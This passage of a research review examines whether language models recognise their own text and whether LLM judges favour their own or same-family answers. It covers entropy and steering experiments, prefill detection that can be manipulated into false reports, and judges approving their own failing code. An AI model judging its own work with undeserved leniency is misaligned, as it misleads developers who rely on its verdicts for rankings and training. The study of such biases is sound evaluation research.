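| Supervised fine-tuning | −0.121 | −0.139 |
| Preference training | −0.567 | −0.325 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.581 | no such stage |

Some of this is chatbot style in general. Stories from the post-trained OLMo-2 models were 7 to 9 percent less surprising to the other family's base model than stories from OLMo-2's base model, and for Zephyr the drop was 24 to 25 percent. Almost all of that drop came with supervised fine-tuning. Preference training made the stories more familiar to models in their own family but no more predictable to the other family's base model.

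Nik Khah and Bahreini isolated the family-specific part by calculating the same difference with the other family's models and subtracting it. This left 0.692 of the 1.015 nats between OLMo-2's most and least familiar stages, or about two thirds. For Zephyr, a little under half remained. The top and bottom rows of the table exaggerate the change because each contains stories by one of the two models doing the scoring, and a model tends to assign high probability to its own samples. OLMo-2's two middle stages don't have this problem and still fall in the same order.

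The researchers also asked every checkpoint to judge which of two stories was better. Greater familiarity with a style did not clearly increase the preference for predictable writing. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point, although the data are consistent with a rise of about five points on the most uneven pairs. The judges saw only the other family's stories, so these results don't show how they would rate their own family's.

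### How surprise affects the next prediction

G. and Lindsey wanted to know how reading one's own text could lower entropy. They suspected that the model keeps track of how surprising each token is and becomes more confident when the text goes as expected. To test this, they took a fixed passage and recorded the model's entropy, $H$. They then added one possible next token, whose surprise was $S$, and recorded the new entropy, $H'$. Repeating this with likely and unlikely tokens gave roughly a straight line:

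$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The left side is the relative change in entropy. The fraction on the right is the excess surprise, which is zero when the token's surprise equals the average under the model's predictions. The slope $a$ measures how strongly entropy changes with excess surprise, and $\beta$ is the relative change when excess surprise is zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $a$ is 0.2, the entropy is 1 nat and the new token's surprise is 2 nats. If $\beta$ is zero, entropy rises to 1.2 nats. If $\beta$ is −0.3, entropy falls to 0.9 nats, even though the token is more surprising than expected. With the same $\beta$, a token with the expected surprise of 1 nat lowers entropy to 0.7 nats.

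A model's own tokens have zero excess surprise on average, while another writer's usually have more and so tend to make the model less confident. The slope was similar for the base version of Llama-3.1-70B on web text and for the chat version both on web text and in a conversation. But $\beta$ was close to zero on web text and strongly negative in the conversation, where the model became more confident even after a token with no excess surprise. The conversational measurements came from the start of an answer, where the first word may determine much of what follows, so position may explain some of this difference.

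Since the slopes are similar, a base model might be expected to show a gap too. One possible reason it doesn't is that base models write varied text, while chatbots mostly choose likely words. A chatbot's answer may therefore be no more surprising to a base model than the base model's own writing. Post-training makes the model's predictions much narrower, so another writer's word choices fall outside them more often.

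The line shows only that surprise and confidence are correlated when the model runs normally, so G. and Lindsey also changed the model's activations directly. They averaged the activations over tokens with similar surprise, then pushed new activations towards one of those averages. Pushing towards high surprise raised the output entropy, and pushing towards low surprise lowered it. The activations also represent entropy itself, but pushing along that representation across a range of 0.93 nats changed the output entropy by only 0.04 to 0.06 nats. The model's confidence therefore depends far more on its internal measure of surprise than on its representation of its own uncertainty.

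### Reporting that someone else began the answer

Researchers can also ask a chatbot directly whether it wrote the opening of its answer. Developers and attackers sometimes write the first words of an answer and let the model continue, which is called prefilling. G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B that there was a 50 percent chance its answer would be prefilled, and asked it to say at the end whether this had happened. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began its answer with "Haggis is".

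Llama's chat version usually settles on a topic before it writes anything, and the researchers suspected that it compares this plan with the answer when judging whether the answer was prefilled. After the model had finished answering, they replaced its stored activations for the user's question with those from another question, "Describe haggis", so that the stored plan matched the answer. Across five topics, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth. When they made the stored plan disagree with an answer the model had written freely, they could get it to report falsely that the answer was prefilled in all eight topics tested.

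They then split the replaced information into a part that lay along the model's representations of surprise and entropy and a part that didn't. The first part had no effect on the verdict, and the second reproduced the whole effect. So in this task the model's report does not depend on the mechanism that makes it more confident on its own text. Researchers therefore can't conclude from a change in entropy alone that a model can report who wrote something, or from a correct report that it relied on familiarity.

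Claude models show a similar dependence on earlier plans. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the experimenter put an unrelated word, "bread", in Claude Opus 4.1's answer, and Opus said it hadn't intended the word. When the experimenter also inserted a representation of bread into the model's activity before that word, Opus accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Inserting the representation after the word didn't have this effect.

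Style can also contribute to such reports. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9 to 35 percent of inserted passages that argued against its usual preferences, and never flagged an untouched passage. Mismatched style mainly affected whether models flagged a passage, while mismatched opinion mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. In some longer tests, hidden formatting tags revealed the insertion.

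### Which texts Llama 3.1 70B claims

A model reading web pages has no earlier plan to consult, so the closest test is to show it a single finished text. In G.'s experiment, which used about 30 one-sentence summaries from each source, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct did far better on this test than the 8B model had.

The model doesn't label memorised passages such as the Declaration of Independence as its own, even though they are highly predictable to it, so low entropy can't be its only criterion. Some other information must outweigh predictability, and the simplest explanation is that the model has learned who wrote the passage. G. found that it can also identify famous authors from short extracts, and that this ability seems to share some internal mechanisms with recognising its own text.

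The model might also compare how predictable a text is for the different characters it can play. For example, if a summary has an average surprise of 0.8 for the assistant and 1.5 for a pirate, the difference of 0.7 is evidence that the assistant wrote it. A famous passage that the model has memorised is easy to predict for any character, so a low surprise, say 0.1 for both, is no evidence that the assistant wrote it.

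G. tested this idea by having Llama judge authorship while playing different characters. For distinctive characters such as the pirate and the dragon, the best predictor of Llama claiming to have written a text was how much more predictable the text was to that character than to the ordinary assistant. G. could find no equivalent comparison for the assistant's own judgements, and the base model didn't work as one.

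It is harder to explain why Llama readily claims its base model's summaries as its own. If post-training gives Llama its own style and teaches it to recognise that style, it should claim text from before post-training less often. A one-sentence summary of a news story may be too short for the two versions' styles to differ much. Llama may also be recognising something the two versions share, which would have to come from pretraining.

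The results were less clear when G. pushed Llama's activations along a direction related to entropy. A strong push one way made the model label nearly every summary as its own, including human ones, and a push the other way made it label almost none as its own. Most of the effect came from changing activations on the words before the summary. When G. changed only those on the summary itself, pushing in either direction made the model less likely to recognise its own text. Entropy-related activity therefore seems to affect how readily the model labels a text as its own, apart from any role in judging the text. The finding about prefilled answers, where this kind of activity played no part, therefore doesn't extend to every question about authorship.

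### Information that never reaches the answer

Post-training doesn't always make models' answers about authorship more accurate. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated the human and AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked human texts as more AI-like than the AI ones.

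On average, post-training made these answers worse at separating AI texts from human ones. Laubrock measured the separation with $d'$, the distance between the average scores for AI and human texts in standard deviations, and it fell by 0.34. In a pilot test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 called at most 7 and 14 percent of their own messages AI-written, respectively, but the prompts had asked for casual group-chat messages and Laubrock had cut each one to 25 words. The question was also about AI in general, so a model could fail it and still recognise its own usual style.

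In another test, the models judged whether statements were true, including statements containing "not". Several base models answered poorly even though classifiers could identify the correct answer from their activations almost perfectly, and post-training corrected their answers. Llama 3 8B's base model may likewise have encoded more about authorship than its answers showed. The entropy results are harder to explain away like this because they don't depend on the model's ability to answer a question.

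Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements about news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became systematically wrong on chat messages. A small amount of labelled training can therefore change a model's answers about authorship without teaching it a reliable general rule.

### Post-training or earlier exposure

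These results suggest that recognition comes mainly from post-training. Llama's base model couldn't identify its own texts, and OLMo's base model showed no lower entropy on its own text. A plausible reason is that, although pretraining data contain plenty of stories and articles about talking machines, it is in post-training that a model is repeatedly trained on text where the assistant speaks as "I". *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counts the phrase "as an AI language model" 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a pretraining corpus, and 2,664 times per billion in a set of instruction-tuning data.

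Those counts come from an older version of Dolma, and newer crawls contain much more chatbot text. OLMo 3's base training also deliberately included assistant-like text. Ettinger and colleagues describe a 100-billion-token stage with instruction data and reasoning traces to prepare the model for post-training. The base model shows no gap, which suggests that some exposure to such text is not enough to produce one. But that text made up a small share of the nearly 6 trillion training tokens, and OLMo 3 hadn't written it.

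A model's own output can't be in its pretraining data, because the model didn't exist when developers collected that data. The closest equivalent is text from its predecessors, and none of these experiments varied the amount of such text in the pretraining data. A test of its effect would pretrain two copies of a model, one on data that include a predecessor's answers and the other on data with equally good text from elsewhere, then give both the same post-training. If the first copy became better than the second at recognising its own text, exposure during pretraining would matter, even though the base model alone showed no sign of it.

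## Models as judges of their own answers

Developers use LLM judges to rank models and choose training data, so a biased judge can do harm whatever the cause. In recent studies, researchers have therefore tried to separate a judge's preference for its own answers from the quality of those answers.

### Deserved and undeserved votes

Suppose a model and a rival answer 100 questions, and exactly one of them is right each time. The model is right on 60. When it then acts as the judge, it votes for its own answer 70 times. Most of those votes may be deserved, so the 70 percent says little about bias. Roytburg and colleagues subtract the deserved share and split the difference into two parts:

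$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,h - a\,(1-m)$$

Here $a$ is the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better, $m$ is how often the judge votes for its own answer on those questions, and $h$ is how often it does so on the others. If $a$ is 0.6, $m$ is 0.9 and $h$ is 0.4, then out of 100 questions the judge wrongly votes for its own answer on 16 and wrongly votes against it on 6, for a bias of 0.10. Because the two errors partly cancel, Roytburg and colleagues focus on $h$, the rate at which the judge votes for its own answer when it is worse.

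Even $h$ can mislead. A model often gets a question wrong because the question is hard for it, and that also makes it a poor judge of the answers. A judge that guessed on every such question would have an $h$ of 0.5 without favouring any model's answers.

### Replacing one wrong answer with another

To allow for this, Roytburg and colleagues keep the question and the better answer, but replace the judge's own worse answer with one from another model that was also worse. They then ask the judge again. If $s(\text{own})$ is the probability the judge gives its own worse answer, and $s(\text{other})$ is the average probability it gives other models' worse answers to the same question, the self-preference is what remains after subtraction:

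$$\Delta = s(\text{own}) - s(\text{other})$$

For example, a judge might give its own wrong answer a probability of 40 percent against the correct one, and give two other models' wrong answers 38 and 34 percent. Those two average 36 percent, so only 4 of the 40 points are specific to the judge's own answer. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 37.6 percent, 4.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers.

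The team applied this control to four earlier experiments. On average, it removed 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results remained statistically significant. The average gives equal weight to 50 combinations of judge and dataset, though the datasets range from large collections of chat answers to a set of 20 maths problems. In 17 of the 50, the judge backed other models' wrong answers at least as strongly as its own, so the control removed 100 percent or more. Capping these reductions at 100 percent would lower the average to about 85 percent.

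The remainder is concentrated in particular judges, many of them large. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.3 70B kept a surplus of 23.3 points and Qwen2.5-72B kept 19.3. These figures come from only 58 and 50 questions respectively, because strong models give few wrong answers to test.

The control also reverses the result for the 2024 summaries. GPT-4 gave its own worse CNN/DailyMail summaries an average probability of 49 percent, but gave other models' worse summaries about 18 points more. On XSUM the gap was about 23 points, and GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. This is a serious objection to the claim that these models favoured their own summaries. However, the samples were small, another model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were worse, and two summaries can both be worse than a third without being equally bad.

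Roytburg and colleagues attribute the part that disappears to the judge's uncertainty. In support, they find that a judge splits its vote on a hard question about as evenly when the wrong answer is its own as when it is another model's (a correlation of 0.85). But a judge that shares a misconception with the other model will confidently back both wrong answers, and the subtraction can't separate this from guessing. As the paper describes the method, any model that also gave a worse answer can serve as the replacement. If some of these models come from the judge's own family, the subtraction also removes some of the judge's preference for that family.

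Asking the judge to reason first does not reliably reduce self-preference. The Qwen judges tended to show more self-preference after the control when they reasoned step by step. Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a test of instruction-following. More effort made the judges slightly more accurate or left their accuracy unchanged, but it did not make them less biased.

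### Large differences between judges

Pombal and colleagues avoided disputes about quality by using criteria that a program can check. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they asked each judge whether a piece of code would pass a particular test, then examined the answers for tests the code had failed. GPT-5 wrongly judged that its own code would pass 128 of the 337 tests it had failed, or 38 percent. That is about 20 times its average error rate for unrelated models' code, which was 1.9 percent.

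GPT-5 is good at programming, so its mistakes may be unusually hard to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared it with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was still 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B, a smaller OpenAI model, and 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, so difficulty explains only part of the gap.

The rest could still have a cause other than favouritism. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when it writes the code, it may misread it the same way when it judges the code, and approve the faulty code for that reason rather than because the code is its own. The matched comparison doesn't rule this out, because two models can fail the same test through different mistakes.

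Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 judges on ordinary chat requests, where no program can check the answer. Two other models scored every answer on a ten-point scale, and the researchers treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equally good. The judges compared pairs of equally good answers in both orders. The bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs written by other models.

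Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a bias close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, choosing them consistently in 74.1 percent of pairs against a baseline of 43.4 percent, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own answers least, choosing them consistently in 19.3 percent of pairs against a baseline of 42.2 percent, a bias of −0.229.

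These scores can reflect a judge's general style preferences as well as a preference for its own answers. Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove those style preferences, but it counts each pair of other models' answers in both directions, so it equals half of the judge's consistent choices whatever style the judge prefers. A judge that always picked the longer answer, and also wrote the longest answers, would get 1.0 − 0.5 = +0.5 even if it ignored who wrote them. Claude's negative score may likewise mean that it prefers a different style from its own. The equal-quality pairs are also approximate, since the two scoring models' ratings correlated at only about 0.66.

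Some judges appear in both studies. In the table, the ratios are from Pombal and colleagues (1 means no bias), and the last column is from Yang and colleagues (0 means no bias).

| Judge | Instruction-following | Programming | Health advice | Chat answers of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 | −0.229 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 | +0.152 |
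| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.03 | +0.181 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 | not tested |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours its own code and, if anything, disfavours its own chat answers. Llama 4 Maverick is lenient with its own code but strict with its own health advice. A single bias figure for each model would hide these differences. Even moderate ratios can affect rankings, though. On the health questions, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model gave itself nearly 11.

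### Judges and their own families

Judges often favour other models from their own family as well. In the programming test, GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to pass a failed answer from GPT-oss-120B as one from an unrelated model. GPT-oss-120B was more lenient towards GPT-5 (a ratio of 8.95) than towards itself (5.97). But on the health questions, the Llama and Claude judges were stricter with their own families.

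*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied family preference separately from self-preference by having no judge rate its own answers. Judges from four families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, compared answers from all four in both orders, making 9,312 judgements. An answer scored 1 if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both, and 0.5 if the winner changed with the order.

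Family preference can be measured by comparing a judge's average score for its own family's answers with the average other judges give the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620, while the other three judges gave them 0.544 on average, so the lift is 7.6 points. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the other judges gave them 0.421, which is also a lift of 7.6 points. Comparing a judge's scores for its own family with its scores for other families is less reliable, because the families' answers differ in quality. Qwen's answers were the strongest, which makes the Qwen judge's bias look like 16 points (0.620 against 0.460). Yi's were the weakest, which hides the Yi judge's bias (0.497 against 0.501).

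All four families had a positive lift, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, averaging 6.7. Adding human verdicts on a subset of the answers did not reduce the effect. The true preference may be larger, because the winner changed with the order of the answers in 55.4 percent of the pairs, and those pairs add nothing to the estimate.

### Familiar text

The preference that remains after these controls has several competing explanations. One is that judges favour text that is easy for them to predict, as most of the judges tested by Wataoka and colleagues did.

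Awuni and colleagues provide the best newer evidence for the familiarity explanation. Each judge gave the tokens in its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave those in other families' answers. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61 percent but remained significant. This doesn't show that familiarity causes 61 percent of the effect, because shared training data could make a family's answers both easier to predict and better by the judge's standards. The team also measured predictability on only the first 400 characters of each answer.

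Pombal and colleagues report evidence that familiarity does not fully explain self-preference. If it did, a judge should treat outputs of similar perplexity alike, whichever model wrote them. For each of nine open models, they sorted the outputs it had judged into quarters by perplexity and calculated the self-preference ratio within each quarter. In the lowest-perplexity quarter, the ratio was still 1.48 for programming, but only 1.03 for health advice and 0.94 for instruction-following.

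This test is too coarse to be conclusive. Even within the lowest quarter, a judge's own outputs may be more predictable to it than the rest. The 95 percent interval for programming is 1.10 to 2.61, and the higher quarters contain too few of the judges' own outputs to be useful. The results suggest that something besides familiarity matters for code, but they do not show how much familiarity contributes elsewhere. Nik Khah and Bahreini's story experiment is another reason for caution, because training that made a style more familiar did not clearly make judges prefer predictable stories.

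An experiment could test directly whether predictability causes a judge to favour its own answers, by making answers more or less predictable to the judge while keeping their quality the same. Researchers have come close to this by rewording answers, although their aim was to make it harder for the judge to recognise its own.

### Recognised text

If judges favour their own answers because they recognise them, the bias should be stronger for answers they identify as their own. Pombal and colleagues asked the nine open models whether they had written each output, then separated the models' own outputs into those they identified correctly and those they didn't. In programming, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for the outputs they identified and 0.72 for the rest. The difference was smaller for health advice (1.01 against 0.78) and uncertain for instruction-following.

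The quality heuristic could produce the same split, however, because a judge may claim a piece of code that looks correct to it.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) changed the text to obscure its authorship. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, giving a short reason for each choice. Each model then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. The analysis included only verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped. When the judge's own answer was wrong, recognising the answer as its own correlated with preferring it (0.63).

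They then had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges recognised their own answers less often and chose the correct rival answer more often. The edits might have made the answers worse, so the researchers also tested the same edits on other models' answers. Those edits affected the judges much less. Thirty human annotators compared 500 answers before and after the edits and saw no difference in quality.

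Figures for four additional judges raise a doubt about the explanation:

| Judge | Recognition before | Recognition after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% | 7.1% | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0% | 65.9% | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2% | 72.9% | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% | 42.8% | 60.6% | 63.9% |

Accuracy is how often the judge chose the correct answer when its own was wrong, while recognition is measured across all its answers. Mistral Small gained the most accuracy, although it already rarely recognised its own answers. Its recognition fell by only about one point, and that small drop is unlikely to have caused the gain.

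Familiarity, rather than recognition, could explain the result. Mahbub and Feng chose small edits because some AI-text detectors rely on such edits changing a text's perplexity most for the model that wrote it. Replacing two words could therefore make an answer less predictable to that model but hardly less predictable to other judges. The experiment shows that wording matters, but not whether this is because models recognise their own wording or because they find it more predictable.

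A more thorough rewording had the opposite effect. Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected this to reduce the bias, but recognition and self-preference both increased. Their explanation is that once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer whose content it agreed with. A judge that answered the question incorrectly is likely to agree with its own wrong answer when it compares the two.

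To test whether style or agreement mattered more, the explanations were swapped, so that the judge's chosen option came with the rival's reasoning and the rival's option came with the judge's. The three stronger models, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, became more inclined to choose the rival's option when it came with their own explanation. The two weaker models became less inclined to do so. For the stronger judges, the explanation could therefore outweigh agreement with the option, although its arguments, and not only its style, may have influenced them.

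Replacing words is an easy but limited remedy. Mahbub and Feng also checked cases where the judge's own answer was right, and concluded that judges generally still preferred it after the edits. When cases with right and wrong answers were counted together, accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by as much as 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B. It fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, which suggests that this judge rejected more of its own correct answers after the edits. Restyling code without changing what it did had similarly mixed effects. When judges compared their own wrong solutions with correct ones from GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 39 to 50 percent for Llama 3.3 70B but stayed at 37 percent for Llama 3.1 70B.

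### Text labelled as the judge's own

A judge may also favour a text because it is labelled as the judge's own. Chae and colleagues tested this with material that contains no model-written prose. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 one-sentence story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, and did this 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale for originality, coherence and two other qualities.

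Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The judges' average preference for their own selections was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score.

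This also counts somewhat against familiarity. The models' choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 51 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. If judges favoured whatever resembled their own habits, they should have preferred their own selections. But judges could favour familiar sentences without favouring familiar ingredients, so the result may not carry over to prose.

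The researchers then labelled each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. They used pairs that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, and the selection's true source had no significant effect. Six judges both raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered scores for those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second.

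The "own" label doesn't raise every score, however. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. It also raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility. The judges may be applying a stereotype about the strengths and weaknesses of model-written proposals, more than simply favouring themselves.

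In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o to match positive and negative words with the names GPT and Gemini, and varied what they told it about its own identity. When told nothing about its identity, it showed no clear preference. When told it was ChatGPT, 94 percent of its pairings favoured GPT, and when told it was Gemini, 0.2 percent did. The effect was much smaller in a more practical task, rating job candidates. When told it was ChatGPT, the model gave 5.17 out of 7 to a candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini.

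These experiments are the clearest evidence that a model's belief about authorship or identity can change its verdicts, because the researchers controlled the belief. But they can't explain self-preference in blind tests, and neither can the swapped labels in the 2024 summary experiment.

### How a judge's taste could reach training

A judge affects what other models learn when developers use its verdicts to choose fine-tuning examples or to reward answers. Suppose a model produces two equally good answers to each request, and developers keep the one the judge prefers. If a share $p$ of the answers has a style the judge likes, and the judge picks that style with probability $w$ when only one of the two answers has it, the share among the kept answers is

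$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,w$$

If $p$ is 0.5 and $w$ is 0.55, the share rises to 52.5 percent after one round. If each new model reproduces the mixture from the previous round and the judge doesn't change, the share reaches about 73 percent after ten rounds. As in the goblin calculation, a small advantage grows when developers repeat the selection.

The outcome would depend on why the judge is biased. Recognising its own answers gives the judge no reason to prefer one over another when its own model wrote all the candidates. A preference for familiar text would still lead it to pick the most predictable ones, which would reduce variety. When the candidates come from several models, either kind of bias would increase the share that comes from the judge's model. Labels saying who wrote an answer would matter only where a developer's system supplies them, as when a model reviews and revises what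 it has just written.

There is little direct evidence for this route. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task better, but they did not train any models to test this. Chae and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues in which self-preference grew as models repeatedly revised their own answers. Revising an answer doesn't retrain the model, so the study shows that self-preference can grow within a task, but not that a new model would inherit it. OpenAI's goblins and the rise in repetition in *Rubric Curriculum RL* show that rewards can change a model's habits, but neither case demonstrated a preference for the judge's own writing. Judges also tend to favour models trained on their output, but this doesn't show what those models learn from the judges.

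A proper test would have equally accurate judges from different model families select answers from the same pool, then train a separate copy of one model on each judge's selections. If each copy's style moved towards its judge's, the judge's preference would have influenced how the copy writes. If each copy also favoured that style when judging answers, it would have acquired the preference itself.

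Developers can reduce the bias by using several judges. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of judges from five families, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from about 20 to 4.2. Mixing families works because the judges' individual preferences partly cancel out, so it can't correct a preference that all the judges share, such as one for model-written text in general. Yang and colleagues instead had judges compare two answers separately on five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and report that this reduced their measure of bias by 31.5 percent on average.

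## Models choosing between human and AI product descriptions

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave language models two descriptions, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would recommend. This experiment is the best-known evidence that models share a preference for AI text, which a mixed panel of judges wouldn't correct.

### Recommending a product, a paper or a film

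The team collected 109 product descriptions from an online shop, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B then generated their own versions. For products, the models received the title and a plain list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. For papers, they received the full text without its abstract. The prompt included an instruction to match the length of the human abstract, because the generated abstracts had been two to three times as long. For films, the models received only the title and year, so they had to use what they had learned in training.

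The same five models then acted as assistants. Each one saw the two descriptions of an item, with no indication of who had written them, and recommended a product or film to buy, or a paper to include in a literature review. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and left out answers that made no clear choice.

Models might choose the AI version simply because it is better written. To check this, the researchers had 13 research assistants make the same choices for texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with six people for each kind of item. They define the bias as how much more often models chose the AI version than people did.

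| Item | Author of the AI version | People chose it | Models chose it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | +53 points |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | +37 points |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | +17 points |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | +11 points |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | +12 points |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 point |

For products, people mostly chose the human description, while models mostly chose the AI one. For papers and films, people also tended to like GPT-4's versions, so a large part of the models' preference could reflect quality. The sample is very small, with six people per category, and the researchers call this part of the study preliminary. Still, sampling error is unlikely to explain the 53-point gap for products.

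Some models also strongly favoured one position. With GPT-4's texts, Llama picked the first product 73 percent of the time, and GPT-4 picked the first film equally often. Qwen picked the second paper about 60 percent of the time. Showing each pair in both orders prevents this bias from favouring either author, but the bias still pulls the results towards 50 percent. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that automatically takes the first option in 80 percent of cases and chooses the AI text in 90 percent of the rest. Overall, it would choose the AI text 58 percent of the time (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90). The models' real preference for AI text may therefore be stronger than the table shows.

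### Style, quality and sales language

Yu (2025) questions whether this is a bias about identity in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*. Nobody told the models who wrote the descriptions, so they may have been responding to superficial features of style. Yu also suggests that the human texts may have been less polished, and recommends a comparison with texts by expert writers.

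In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answer that experts typically write product descriptions and abstracts, since online sellers often hire professional writers and academics work hard on their abstracts. They defend using film summaries by Wikipedia's volunteer editors by arguing that other sites often reuse Wikipedia's text. They accept that the models may show what they call a halo effect, in which a typical AI style makes the item itself seem better. On quality, they point to the comparison with people. Human preference is a reasonable standard for product descriptions, which are meant to appeal to human customers, but the comparison depends on those few research assistants.

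Sales language may be part of the style that models favour. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) had AI agents choose between software tools based on short descriptions, and all five models tested favoured sales copy over neutral wording. In a follow-up with two small GPT-5.4 models, adding several phrases of praise to a tool's description made the models about 43 percentage points more likely to pick it. If the AI product descriptions contained more praise than the sellers' own, this could explain some of the gap, and also why the gap was smaller for abstracts. Comparing the wording of the two sets would be an easy way to check.

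Models don't always prefer AI text. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five models all rated human summaries above AI summaries for informativeness and faithfulness to the source. The AI summaries scored higher on coherence and conciseness. These models had specific qualities to assess, whereas Laurito and colleagues only asked for a recommendation. A preference for AI prose may affect a model's judgment more when the prompt doesn't specify criteria.

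### The table of authors and choosers

Comparing a model's text only with human text can't show whether the model favours its own text beyond this shared preference. For example, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports that nearly all the models tested preferred their own writing to human writing when screening job applicants, but a shared preference would produce the same result.

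Laurito and colleagues' data can separate them, because the same five models wrote the descriptions and made the choices. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt their results from 21,828 valid choices. The results for each kind of item form a table with a row for each of the five models as author and a column for each as chooser. Each cell gives the share of choices in which that chooser picked that author's text over the human version. In the five diagonal cells, a model judged its own text.

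A high number on the diagonal doesn't show self-preference. Suppose models A and B both choose A's descriptions over human ones 90 percent of the time, and B's descriptions over human ones 60 percent of the time. Model A seems to favour its own text, but B chooses A's text just as often. The diagonal average is (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75, and the other two cells have the same average, so the own-model premium is zero.

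Żatuchin's statistical model makes this explicit:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the share of choices in which chooser $j$ picked author $i$'s text, and $\mu$ is the overall level. The term $a_i$ allows some authors to be more popular with everyone, $b_j$ allows some choosers to like AI text more in general, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The premium, $\gamma$, applies only when author and chooser are the same model. In a complete table, every model appears once in each role on the diagonal and four times in each role elsewhere, so differences in popularity cancel out and $\gamma$ is the diagonal average minus the average of the other cells.

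For products, the five diagonal cells average 0.788 and the other twenty average 0.775, a difference of 1.3 percentage points.

| Item | Own text | Other models' text | Premium | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | 0.013 | −0.026 to 0.053 |
| Papers | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | −0.046 to 0.027 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | 0.054 | −0.013 to 0.121 |
| All three | | | 0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 |

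Żatuchin tested how easily chance could produce such numbers by reassigning which chooser counted as each author's "own" model in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of these arrangements gave a combined premium at least as large as the real one. Across the three tables, the model that favoured an author's text most was the author itself in 4 of 15 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance.

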